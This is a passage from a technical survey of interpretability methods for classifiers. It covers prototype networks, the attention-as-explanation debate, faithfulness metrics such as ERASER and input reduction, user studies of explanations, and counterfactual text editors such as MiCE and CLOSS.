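Clst, the cluster cost, is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training image and any prototype of its class, averaged over all training images. Sep, the separation cost, is minus the same average for prototypes of the other classes. Minimizing both pulls each image toward a prototype of its own species and away from prototypes of other species. If a sparrow prototype represented a feature common to many birds, such as an eye, it would also match other species, and both Sep and the negative weights would penalize this.

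The second stage, projection, lets people see a prototype without a decoder. It replaces each prototype with the encoding of a patch from a real photograph, and the program shows that patch. Because projection changes the model, it could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that the score of the correct class can fall only by a limited amount if the prototypes move a short enough distance. Their proof assumes that prototypes of other classes have zero weight, a condition the third stage only approaches.

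ProtoPNet's accuracy on photographs of cars was within 3% of the same network's accuracy without prototypes. Chen and colleagues also combined several ProtoPNets to match some of the best image classifiers of the time, but a reader then has several sets of prototypes to examine.

### From patches to passages

Unlike a photograph, which divides naturally into a grid, a text can be divided into different kinds of units. ProSeNet (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied the ideas behind both earlier networks to recurrent networks and compared the whole text with each prototype. This works when a text has one subject and one tone. But a single vector for the toy review has to represent both the praise for the acting and the complaint about the plot, so the closest prototype may match only one of them, or neither.

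ProtoryNet, by Hong and colleagues, replaces each sentence of a text with its most similar prototype and passes the resulting sequence to a recurrent network, so the explanation can show a review moving from praise to disappointment. The toy review would still get only one prototype because it is a single sentence. ProtoLens, by Wei and Zhu, learns which spans of a text to compare with each prototype, and these spans can be shorter than a sentence.

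Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoSiTex*, cut the text at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons. The toy review then has two segments, "brilliant acting" and "but the plot is dull and slow". They designed the method for texts that need several labels, and collected 3,002 hotel reviews in which annotators marked eight aspects, such as food and location, and the phrases that mentioned them. Each segment takes the label scores of its closest prototype. The program adds these scores over the text and caps the sum at 1, so a review that mentions the food in one segment and the location in another can get both labels.

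A text prototype can be illustrated with the nearest training text, just as an image prototype is illustrated with an image patch. ProtoSiTex finds several training segments close to each prototype and has Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, summarize what they have in common. The summary is easier to read than a list of segments, but the classifier never uses it, and the other model's guess at what the segments share could be plausible but wrong.

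Choosing good examples is also a linguistic problem. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) report that Hong called for formal requirements on text prototypes. They quote one set of conditions from linguistics, under which a prototype must be an affirmative statement in the active voice and indicative mood, with a nominative subject. "The plot is dull" meets these conditions, but "Not worth the ticket" does not, even though it is typical of a bad review.

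In 2022, Das and colleagues presented ProtoTEx, a method for handling labels that have no typical examples, and used it to detect propaganda in news articles. Propaganda has recognizable features, such as loaded language, but articles without it share no particular features. SEDC had the same difficulty with default labels such as "not objectionable". Das and colleagues added negative prototypes for the class that lacks such features, and trained the two kinds of prototype in alternation. They reported that ProtoTEx was as accurate as BART-large, the language model it was built on, and more accurate than BERT-large.

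In their user study, people without expertise recognized propaganda better when they saw the prototype explanations. This is evidence that well-chosen examples can teach people a task, but it doesn't show that the participants understood the classifier. Hase and Bansal tested that kind of understanding in 2020 by asking people to predict a model's output.

All these models replace the classifier. ProtoSurE, from *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026), instead trains a separate model with sentence prototypes to imitate the labels a large language model assigns.

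### The price in accuracy

The fairest way to measure how much performance a classifier loses by using prototypes is to compare it with an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder. Nareti and colleagues published results for both kinds with six encoders, but not side by side. Each cell below gives the ordinary classifier's result first and ProtoSiTex's second. Results are accuracies in percent for film reviews and tweets, and macro-F1 scores for hotel reviews.

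| Encoder | IMDb film reviews | Emotions in tweets | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 96.34 / 96.57 | 83.18 / 84.17 | 87.23 / 87.22 |
| ELECTRA | 95.07 / 95.10 | 81.14 / 81.28 | 86.78 / 84.46 |
| XLNet | 94.68 / 94.90 | 77.20 / 77.97 | 86.95 / 83.87 |
| Nomic Embed Text V2 | 93.67 / 93.70 | 81.91 / 83.11 | 83.06 / 81.33 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 96.72 / 96.89 | 82.69 / 83.81 | 84.14 / 78.52 |
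| Qwen3 (4B) | 96.33 / 96.47 | 78.68 / 78.96 | 81.34 / 76.81 |

On film reviews and tweets, where each text has one label, the prototype version did slightly better than an ordinary classifier with every encoder. On the hotel reviews it did worse with every encoder, by up to 5.6 points, though the difference with RoBERTa-Large was negligible. This is odd because ProtoSiTex was designed for texts with several labels and had phrase-level annotations to learn from on this dataset. Nareti and colleagues describe the hotel reviews as one of the tasks where it makes clear gains, which is true compared with older prototype models but not with ordinary classifiers that use the same encoder.

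They also ran the older prototype models again on the same data:

| Model | Unit compared with prototypes | IMDb accuracy | Tweet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | whole text | 86.69% | 73.24% |
| ProtoryNet | sentence | 88.21% | 72.90% |
| ProtoTEx | whole text | 92.39% | 75.28% |
| ProtoLens | learned spans | 91.10% | 50.59% |
| ProtoSiTex | segment between punctuation marks | 96.57% | 84.17% |
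| RoBERTa-Large, no prototypes | none | 96.34% | 83.18% |

The table compares encoders as much as units, because the older models were designed around older encoders. The apparent advantage of smaller units may therefore come partly from the encoders. Some of the new runs also appear to have gone wrong. On the hotel reviews, ProSeNet and ProtoLens have the same scores on all three measures. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, which a classifier gets by giving every review the same labels. GAProtoNet, another prototype model from 2025, reached 96.53% on the film reviews in the same comparison, practically the same as ProtoSiTex.

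Adding a prototype layer to a strong encoder seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, in sentiment classification. There is less evidence for harder tasks, and most of it comes from the people who built the models.

### When "this" does not look like "that"

In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues raised the most damaging objection, that two images can be close in the network's internal space and look nothing alike to a person. They showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a photograph could make ProtoPNet match a prototype with an unrelated part of the image. Even ordinary JPEG compression could distort its matches. They did not reject prototype networks altogether, but an explanation of the form "this looks like that" fails if the reader can't see the resemblance.

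The same problem occurs in unaltered photographs. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case in which ProtoTree, a prototype network shaped like a decision tree, gave similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may not look alike to a human. The scores are also hard to interpret. In ProtoPNet, squared distances of 0.01 and 0.0001 give similarities of 4.6 and 8.5, and the reader has no indication of whether that difference matters.

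A match also doesn't show what the two patches have in common. A bird's wing may match a prototype because of its color, shape or texture. In text, "the plot is dull and slow" may match "tedious story" because both are complaints, both concern the plot, or both are short. Showing several examples for each prototype narrows the possibilities but still leaves the reader to guess. Another network, LucidPPN, separates color from the other features, so a reader can at least tell whether color was responsible.

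Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested three image networks with 22 measures. The networks were ProtoPNet; ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes; and PIPNet, which learns from two altered versions of each photograph and is penalized when corresponding patches activate different prototypes. They changed the brightness, contrast and color of test photographs, blurred and compressed them, and recorded how far the prototype matches shifted. PIPNet was the most stable, as expected from its training. ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly responded to general colors and shapes.

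No network had prototypes that reliably represented one part of a bird. A prototype might seem to represent the beak in one photograph and something else in the next. Someone who looked at a single explanation could easily misunderstand what the prototype represented, because the inconsistency is visible only across many images.

The results for the bird photographs also show how much a reader would have to take in:

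| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes active per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest one in that photograph. ProtoPNet has 1,348 active prototypes, while an explanation shows perhaps five. But over 99% of the weights in ProtoPNet's last layer were practically zero, so only about 14 prototypes have any influence on the score of a given species, roughly the same number as in PIPNet. A reader could check 14 matches to see why a sparrow got its score, though not why each of the other 199 species got a lower one.

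About one in five of ProtoPNet's remaining weights were negative, so its explanations must include statements such as "this does not look like that", which people find harder to follow. PIPNet allows only positive weights and was still the most accurate of the three.

The pruned version of ProtoPNet lacks the prototypes that seem to represent background, such as leaves or sky. Schlinge and colleagues concluded from its lower accuracy that these prototypes had played a significant part in the classification. But accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between their training runs, so this is weak evidence. They also trained all three networks under uniform conditions and got accuracies 5 to 10% below those originally published, so better-trained networks might have better prototypes.

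### Too many prototypes, or too few

Giving each class a fixed number of prototypes leads to duplicates, because many parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single ones. If several sparrow species share a striped wing, ProtoPNet has to store a prototype of it for each species. ProtoPool reduces this duplication by letting classes share prototypes. On car photographs, it was slightly more accurate than ProtoPNet (83.3% against 82.6%) with about a tenth as many prototypes. On birds, its accuracy was about three points lower, and many of its prototypes covered the background.

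Text models can also learn prototypes that are redundant or rarely used. ProtoryNet removes rarely used prototypes after training, and ProtoSiTex adds a penalty for prototypes that point in similar directions. Nareti and colleagues found that adding prototypes improved results on hotel reviews up to a point, after which the extra ones were redundant. According to Elhadri and colleagues, nobody knows how to determine the best number. Ten prototypes are easier to read than a hundred, but each would have to represent about a tenth of all reviews and would therefore be vague.

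Training the same network twice can also produce different prototypes. Both sets may classify equally well, so neither is the definitive list of typical cases. This is a smaller fault than it would be in a post hoc method, where two runs can give different explanations of the same model, because here each set belongs to a different model. But someone who wants to learn what typical complaints look like should not put too much trust in a single run.

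Most of this evidence concerns images. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 dealt with images and only two with text. Their selection understates the work on text, since it included no papers from the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where ProtoTEx and ProtoLens appeared. Still, researchers have not tested text prototypes in a comparison as broad as the one by Schlinge and colleagues.

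### The part that stays closed

A prototype network is transparent once it has computed the similarities between the input and the prototypes. In ProtoPNet, anyone can multiply these similarities by the weights and get the same label. But the similarities depend entirely on the vectors the encoder produces, and how it turns a photograph or a sentence into a vector is as obscure as in any other neural network. Elhadri and colleagues go further and say that these models are not intrinsically interpretable in practice, because nothing in the training gives the prototypes a meaning that people would recognize.

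Nareti and colleagues call their model, ProtoSiTex, "semi-interpretable" for a related reason. An attention mechanism first mixes information from all the segments into each prototype's representation, and a small neural network turns the result into label scores. The similarities only determine which prototype's scores a segment receives. The statement "this segment resembles that prototype" is therefore true but omits much of the computation behind the label.

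Nareti and colleagues report several mistakes by ProtoSiTex. It labeled the tweet "i love ur angry comments" as anger, apparently because of one strong word. Another review praised a spacious room and a view of the valley, but the model gave it only the label for rooms and missed the one for location. In a film review, they judged every segment's prototype to be correct, but the final label was wrong. They attribute this to the step that combines the segments, where a few strong phrases can outweigh the rest. The toy review could cause the same problem, because one segment resembles praise and the other a complaint, and a list of matching prototypes does not tell the reader which one should determine the label.

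Elhadri and colleagues suggest testing what a match depends on by changing one property of the input, such as the color of a bird's head, and checking whether the prototype still responds. A reader of the toy review could replace "dull" with "long" and see how far the similarity to "tedious story" falls. This would be a perturbation test of one step inside a model designed to explain its own predictions.

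## Tests of whether explanations are faithful and useful, 2018–2024

Researchers usually presented a new explanation method with a few examples in which the highlighted words looked sensible. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead repeatedly removed the word that a model's confidence depended on least, stopping just before the label changed. If importance scores mean what they seem to, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the label.

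The toy classifier passes this test. It gives the review "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow" a probability of 0.832 of being negative. The test removes "brilliant" first, because doing so raises that probability, then the six words without weight, and then "slow". Only "dull" remains, and the classifier still gives it a probability of 0.802 of being negative.

Removing words from a neural network's input while keeping its answer unchanged mostly left nonsense. One network correctly answered a question about a passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" remained of the question. Crowd workers scored 80.6 out of 100 on the full questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones. They preferred the reduced texts to texts shortened at random only 42% to 62% of the time, depending on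 the task. All the main tasks had two inputs, such as a question and a passage. Feng and colleagues report similar results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but give no figures.

They blamed the networks more than the scores. In another example, a passage described where two football teams had practiced, and the question was where the Broncos had practiced. "Broncos" got the lowest importance score of any word in the question. Without that word nobody could have answered, but the network still gave the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9. The low score was therefore accurate, because the network hardly used the word. The scores were also unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from most to least important when a single other word was removed.

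Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further, rewarding them for being unsure about reduced texts. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on such questions rose to 51.6, with no loss of accuracy on the originals. Other models may not have needed this further training. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to a BERT classifier that judged opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, and most of the reduced examples it discusses made sense. However, those examples were selected, and the procedure never removed the words that named the aspect.

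### The attention dispute

Many people at the time didn't compute importance scores, because their networks' attention weights seemed to supply them. A recurrent network with attention turns each word into a vector, gives each vector a weight, and classifies the text from the weighted average. The weights add to 1 and are easy to display as a heatmap. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if these weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

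Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ for the first comparison, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at about 0.37 and with the effect of deleting each word at about 0.30. On newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball, neither figure exceeded 0.14. Gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other considerably better than with attention. Attention agreed much better with gradients (about 0.65 on the film reviews) in a simple network that processes each word separately. A recurrent network mixes information between words, so the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", and Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the weaker agreement.

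"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) describes experiments that changed a network's attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. A second test searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network had put most weight on "waste". Moving that weight to "was" gave practically the same output, although a reader of the new heatmap would have drawn a different conclusion. The main exception was a classifier that looked for diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When it found the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few specific terms decided the label.

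Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of attention with gradients and deletion but not the experiments with altered weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with all the others, so it would not have produced the weights inserted by hand. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 vectors can lead to the same single output. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without it being the only one.

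They proposed four tests of their own:

- Train the same network with equal weights for all words. If it does as well, attention has nothing to explain.
- Train the network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Give the weights to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and check whether they help it classify.
- Train a complete second network, the adversary, to copy the first network's outputs with different attention.

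The adversary's training minimizes

difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how much it gains from moving its attention elsewhere. The table shows the main results as F1 scores for the positive class, where 1 is perfect. The last three columns refer to the simpler network.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
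|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

Attention was almost unnecessary on the two news datasets, so changing the weights there was bound to have little effect. Elsewhere, the original weights helped the simple network, which suggests that they do contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were a worse guide than the original's on every dataset except anemia, and on the two sets of film reviews they were worse even than equal weights. (On the anemia data, the adversary had not moved its attention as far from the original.)

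But the adversarial models still classified well. On IMDb, the model whose attention weights were such a poor guide had an F1 of 0.905. A network can therefore classify well while its attention heatmap shows little about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should make people cautious about looking to attention for the one true explanation. Jain and Wallace had been right about the danger, although their hand-made weights exaggerated it. The result may be partly specific to classification, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training did not produce clearly different attention for question answering and inference.

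### Separating faithfulness from plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, thought such disputes continued because researchers rarely stated what they were testing. Some wanted explanations that people find convincing (plausibility), others wanted explanations that are true of the model (faithfulness), and many papers conflated the two. A plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may leave a judge worse off than no explanation.

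An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of the explanation or human-provided correct labels. They also argue that models described as interpretable by design should be tested, because that description is a claim that needs proof. By these rules, Feng and colleagues' crowd workers showed only that the reduced texts were implausible.

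Jacovi and Goldberg also found that existing tests depend on three assumptions. The first, used in Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary test, is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so an explanation method should treat them alike. The second, used in Jain and Wallace's test with altered weights, is that a model reasons similarly whenever its inputs and outputs are similar. The third, used in deletion tests, is that each word contributes independently of the others, which is false for phrases such as "not good".

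None of these assumptions holds strictly, and any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or even for a single text, instead of asking whether a method is faithful in general. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) went further and called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

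### ERASER's two scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets, including film reviews and claims to check against a source, in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each label. The benchmark gives separate numerical scores for plausibility and faithfulness.

Plausibility is the overlap with these human rationales. Suppose an annotator marks "dull and slow" in the toy review and a program picks "dull" and "slow". Both picks are in the human rationale, but they cover only two of its three words, so the F1 is 0.8. The program loses points for leaving out "and", which has no weight in the classifier.

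DeYoung and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting words. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the text x, and let r be the words in the explanation:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A comprehensive explanation includes all the words the model needed, so removing them should lower the probability of the predicted label a lot. A sufficient explanation includes enough words for the model to reach the same label, so keeping only those words should lower the probability very little. Both scores measure the drop in probability, so a good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

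When the explanation is the words "dull" and "slow", removing them lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.832 to 0.250, and keeping only them raises it from 0.832 to 0.931. The table compares this explanation with two others.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| dull, slow | 0.582 | −0.099 |
| dull | 0.307 | 0.030 |
| brilliant | −0.099 | 0.582 |

The sufficiency score for "dull" and "slow" together is negative because removing "brilliant" raises the model's confidence. "Dull" alone is nearly sufficient but not comprehensive, since "slow" remains when "dull" is removed. "Brilliant" fails both tests, as it should. DeYoung and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point and considered the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

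### A comparison of nine techniques

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used a similar deletion test in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They explained the predictions of a transformer, a convolutional network and an LSTM on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences. They compared several gradient-based scores with LIME, sampled Shapley values and occlusion, which removes one word at a time. To measure faithfulness, they masked more and more of the highest-scoring words and recorded how quickly the network's performance fell. They also tested whether the scores agreed with human rationales, whether they reflected the model's confidence, and whether similar models and similar texts produced similar scores.

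Gradient-based scores did best overall across tasks and networks. LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion took longer to compute and were considerably less faithful. This is surprising because all three work by removing words, as the test does. The results were an argument for using gradients, but only for people with access to the model's weights.

### Why deletion scores can mislead

Comprehensiveness compares a model's prediction on a full review with its prediction after the explanation's words are removed, and sufficiency compares it with the prediction on those words alone. Both altered texts are out-of-distribution for a fine-tuned encoder, whose training did not determine how it should classify a fragment such as "dull slow".

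Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argued that a model's output on texts with words removed depends partly on factors a reader does not have in mind, such as the model's random initialization and its general leaning towards one label. Two encoders could treat every complete review alike, yet one might label almost any fragment negative and the other almost any fragment positive. For the words "dull" and "slow", the negative-leaning encoder would give near-zero comprehensiveness and good sufficiency, while the positive-leaning one would give high comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency. The difference in scores would come from how the encoders handle fragments, not from how they handle the full review.

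One proposed remedy was to include texts with missing words in the training data, so that the model learns how to handle them. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it requires retraining, so the explanation describes the retrained model rather than the one already in use. Customers of a commercial model also can't retrain it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal also compared methods on six text classification datasets. Only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat random search. It was ahead of the next best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. But it searches directly for the words that score best on these measures, and random search also keeps the best-scoring set it tries. LIME and integrated gradients do not aim at these scores, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage and doesn't show that their explanations are no better than chance.

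### Planted shortcuts

Another way to test an explanation is to arrange in advance what the model will rely on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) inserted made-up tokens into some of the training texts and let these tokens determine the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. They confirmed that a model had learned the shortcut by checking that it almost perfectly classified new texts containing the tokens. A faithful method should then rank those tokens at the top, and researchers can check this without deleting anything from the text being explained.

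"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" tested LIME, integrated gradients and two simpler gradient scores on BERT and LSTM models. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with the simplest shortcut. With BERT, the length of the gradient vector identified the shortcut tokens well, while the more common gradient times input often missed them. Both scores use the same gradient and differ only in how they reduce each token's vector to a single number.

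The results support Atanasova and colleagues' finding that gradients can work well, but not the idea that one family of methods is best everywhere. Bastings and colleagues advised people to repeat the test for their own model and task. Passing the test is limited evidence, because a single strange token is easier to find than a cue spread over several ordinary phrases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, still describes such measurement as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can differ between tasks and models.

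### Can people predict the model?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested usefulness by asking people to predict a model's output. They compared LIME, Anchors, a prototype model, a method that shows a path of edits to the opposite label, and a combination of all four. They used film reviews and a table of census records.

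About 30 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics made more than 2,000 predictions in two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, students studied examples of the model's output and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again.
- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

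Hase and Bansal showed students the new inputs in the forward test without explanations, because an explanation such as a list of negative words gives away the label. They also balanced cases in which the model was right and wrong, so that students could not do well just by working out the correct label themselves.

Few explanations clearly helped students predict the model's behavior. LIME improved predictions on the census records by about 11 percentage points, and the prototype model helped in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, no method clearly improved predictions when the two tests were combined. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Each condition had only a few students, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the results weaken the case that Ribeiro and colleagues had made for Anchors. Their students had predicted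 models better with Anchors than with LIME, though those tests did not include text classification.

### Speed, satisfaction and trust

Cesarini and colleagues combined automatic measures with a user study, both on IMDb reviews. They first measured how closely simple surrogate models imitated a support vector machine with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A logistic regression agreed with it on 99% of reviews, and a decision tree with 20 rules on 76%. They concluded that explanations based on feature scores match the model more closely than rule-based ones. But their support vector machine was linear and used word counts, so a logistic regression was almost certain to imitate it well. The result might not hold for a fine-tuned encoder.

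Among the local methods, LIME's scores correlated at 0.92 with the changes in output when words were altered. The researchers could not test SHAP on the full vocabulary because it needed more than 64 GB of memory. Rules from Anchors applied to 7% of reviews on average and were correct 65% of the time. Anchors requires 95% precision, but it checks this only on altered copies of one review.

In the user study, 42 people recruited online labeled reviews as positive or negative, with and without an explanation as a hint. Cesarini and colleagues treated shorter response times as a sign of usefulness. People mostly responded faster with rules and generally slower with word scores, and the researchers found Anchors the most useful. Each participant also rated four explanations of one review from 1 to 5 and chose the most trustworthy explanation of another.

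| Explanation | Scope | Average satisfaction | Times chosen as most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | global | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | local | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | local | 2.55 | 2 |

Anchors was the most useful as measured by response time, but only one of 39 people trusted it most. This agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. But the two studies measured different kinds of help. Cesarini and colleagues' participants labeled the reviews themselves and never had to predict the classifier's output, so an explanation could speed them up without teaching them anything about the classifier. Some of those who chose the decision tree said its words were "really related to the movie", which describes the review rather than the classifier.

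## Programs that rewrite a text until the label changes, 2020–2022

Gardner and colleagues thought a program could not reliably write counterfactual texts for testing. Programs that flipped a classifier's label by changing words already existed, but they were built to fool classifiers rather than explain them.

### Attacks that already flipped labels

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, uses gradients to rank every possible substitution without running the classifier on each one. If a word's embedding changes from e to e′, the output changes by approximately

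(e′ − e) · (gradient of the output with respect to e)

This estimate is exact in the toy classifier, where replacing "dull" with "gripping" raises the score by 1.4 − (−1.5) = 2.9, more than any other single substitution. It is only approximate in a neural network, and several substitutions may be needed. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the most promising altered texts at each stage and extends each by one more substitution.

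TextFooler (2020) needs only black-box access to the classifier. It removes words one at a time to find the important ones, then replaces those with their closest neighbors in an embedding space adjusted to push antonyms apart. It rejects substitutes that are a different part of speech or that change the text's meaning too much, as measured by another model.

Those restrictions follow from the aim of an attack. An adversarial example must change the classifier's label but leave the correct label unchanged. "Brilliant acting, but the plot is tedious and sluggish" is an adversarial version of the toy review. Any reader would still call it negative, but the toy classifier has no weights for "tedious" and "sluggish" and gives it a 0.750 probability of being positive.

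A counterfactual explanation may change the correct label too, and often does, as when "gripping" replaces "dull". McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, add that its changes should be noticeable, realistic and understandable, whereas an attacker wants them to go unnoticed. Explanations and attacks can overlap. The "tedious and sluggish" version, for example, would also help an engineer because it exposes gaps in the classifier's vocabulary.

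An attack must change the classifier's label without changing the text's correct label, which makes it harder than an explanation, which can change both. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, ran TextFooler on short film reviews with and without its restrictions on meaning. TextFooler flipped 77.7% of the labels with the restrictions and 87.3% without them.

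### Finding words that fit

An explanation should also read like something a person might write. In 2020, Yang and colleagues worked on this for classifiers of financial text by replacing single words with grammatically plausible alternatives. According to *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020), the method relied on antonyms and on word lists compiled by hand for each label. A new subject or set of labels would need new lists.

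Masked language models made the lists unnecessary. BERT, one such model, was trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it can propose substitutes for any word in a sentence. If "dull" is hidden in the toy review, BERT will propose adjectives that can describe a plot.

But most of these suggestions won't change the label. The most likely adjectives between "brilliant acting, but" and "and slow" are other criticisms. In *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2020) replaced one random word per text with BERT's suggestion, and the label changed for only 11% of short Yelp reviews. A program therefore has to steer the language model towards the other label, and the methods of 2020 to 2022 differ mainly in how they do this.

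### MiCE: an editor that is told the target label

Ross and colleagues trained a separate model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text with words that fit a given label. They started from T5, a language model that can fill a gap with several words. In each training text, they hid between 20% and 55% of the words, choosing those with the largest gradients in the classifier. They then put the text's label in front and trained the editor to restore the hidden words. If someone writes "positive" in front of a negative review with gaps, the editor tends to fill the gaps with praise.

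To explain a label, MiCE looks for the smallest set of gaps that is enough to change it:

1. Write the target label in front of the text and hide a share of the words, again those with the largest gradients.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each result.
3. Search for the smallest share that works by repeatedly halving the range, which starts at 0 to 55%.
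4. If no version has the target label, keep the three best and start another round, up to a total of three.

The table shows results for three classifiers based on RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. RACE is a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. Fluency compares a language model's error in predicting the words of the edited text with its error on the original, and 1 means no difference.

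| Dataset | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| 20 Newsgroups, six categories | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| RACE | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

The flip rate is a poor measure of the editor's quality. An untrained T5 flipped 99.5% of the film reviews, probably because the search tries so many versions that one of them nearly always works. But its edits were twice as large as the trained editor's, at 36.0% of the text. Hiding random words instead of those with large gradients produced edits of 25.7%. Training the editor and using the classifier's gradients therefore mainly made the edits smaller.

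Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with the human edits in Gardner and colleagues' IMDb contrast set, using 76 reviews for which the human edit had changed the classifier's label. On average, people had changed 14.9% of the text and MiCE 17.9%, but MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that the people had altered. This is not necessarily a fault, because the people were trying to change the correct label, while MiCE was designed to change the label the classifier assigned.

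One film review in the paper praises the acting and the story and ends with "7/10". When MiCE changed the rating to "4/10", the classifier labeled the review negative, although the rest of the text still praised the film. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that had changed at most 5% of a review. MiCE removed low ratings unusually often when the target label was positive, and high ratings when it was negative. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on the score and could ignore the rest of the review.

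MiCE is slow, taking about 15 seconds for an average film review. Unlike SEDC's explanations, its edits aren't necessarily irreducible, so part of an edit may well be enough to change the label.

### CLOSS: optimizing embeddings, then finding words

Pope and Fern went back to the optimization that Wachter and colleagues had used on tables. Their method, CLOSS, looks for altered embeddings E′ that minimize

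cross-entropy(M(E′), y′) + the sum over all positions j of |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

where M is the classifier and y′ the target label. The cross-entropy is small when M gives y′ a high probability, and the sum keeps most of the embeddings close to their original values.

Because the altered embeddings match no real words, CLOSS passes them through the classifier's encoder and uses a language model to predict which words are likely at each position. It does this at 30 points during the optimization, which gives 30 candidates for each position. Fine-tuning had changed the encoder, so Pope and Fern retrained the language model's final layer to match it.

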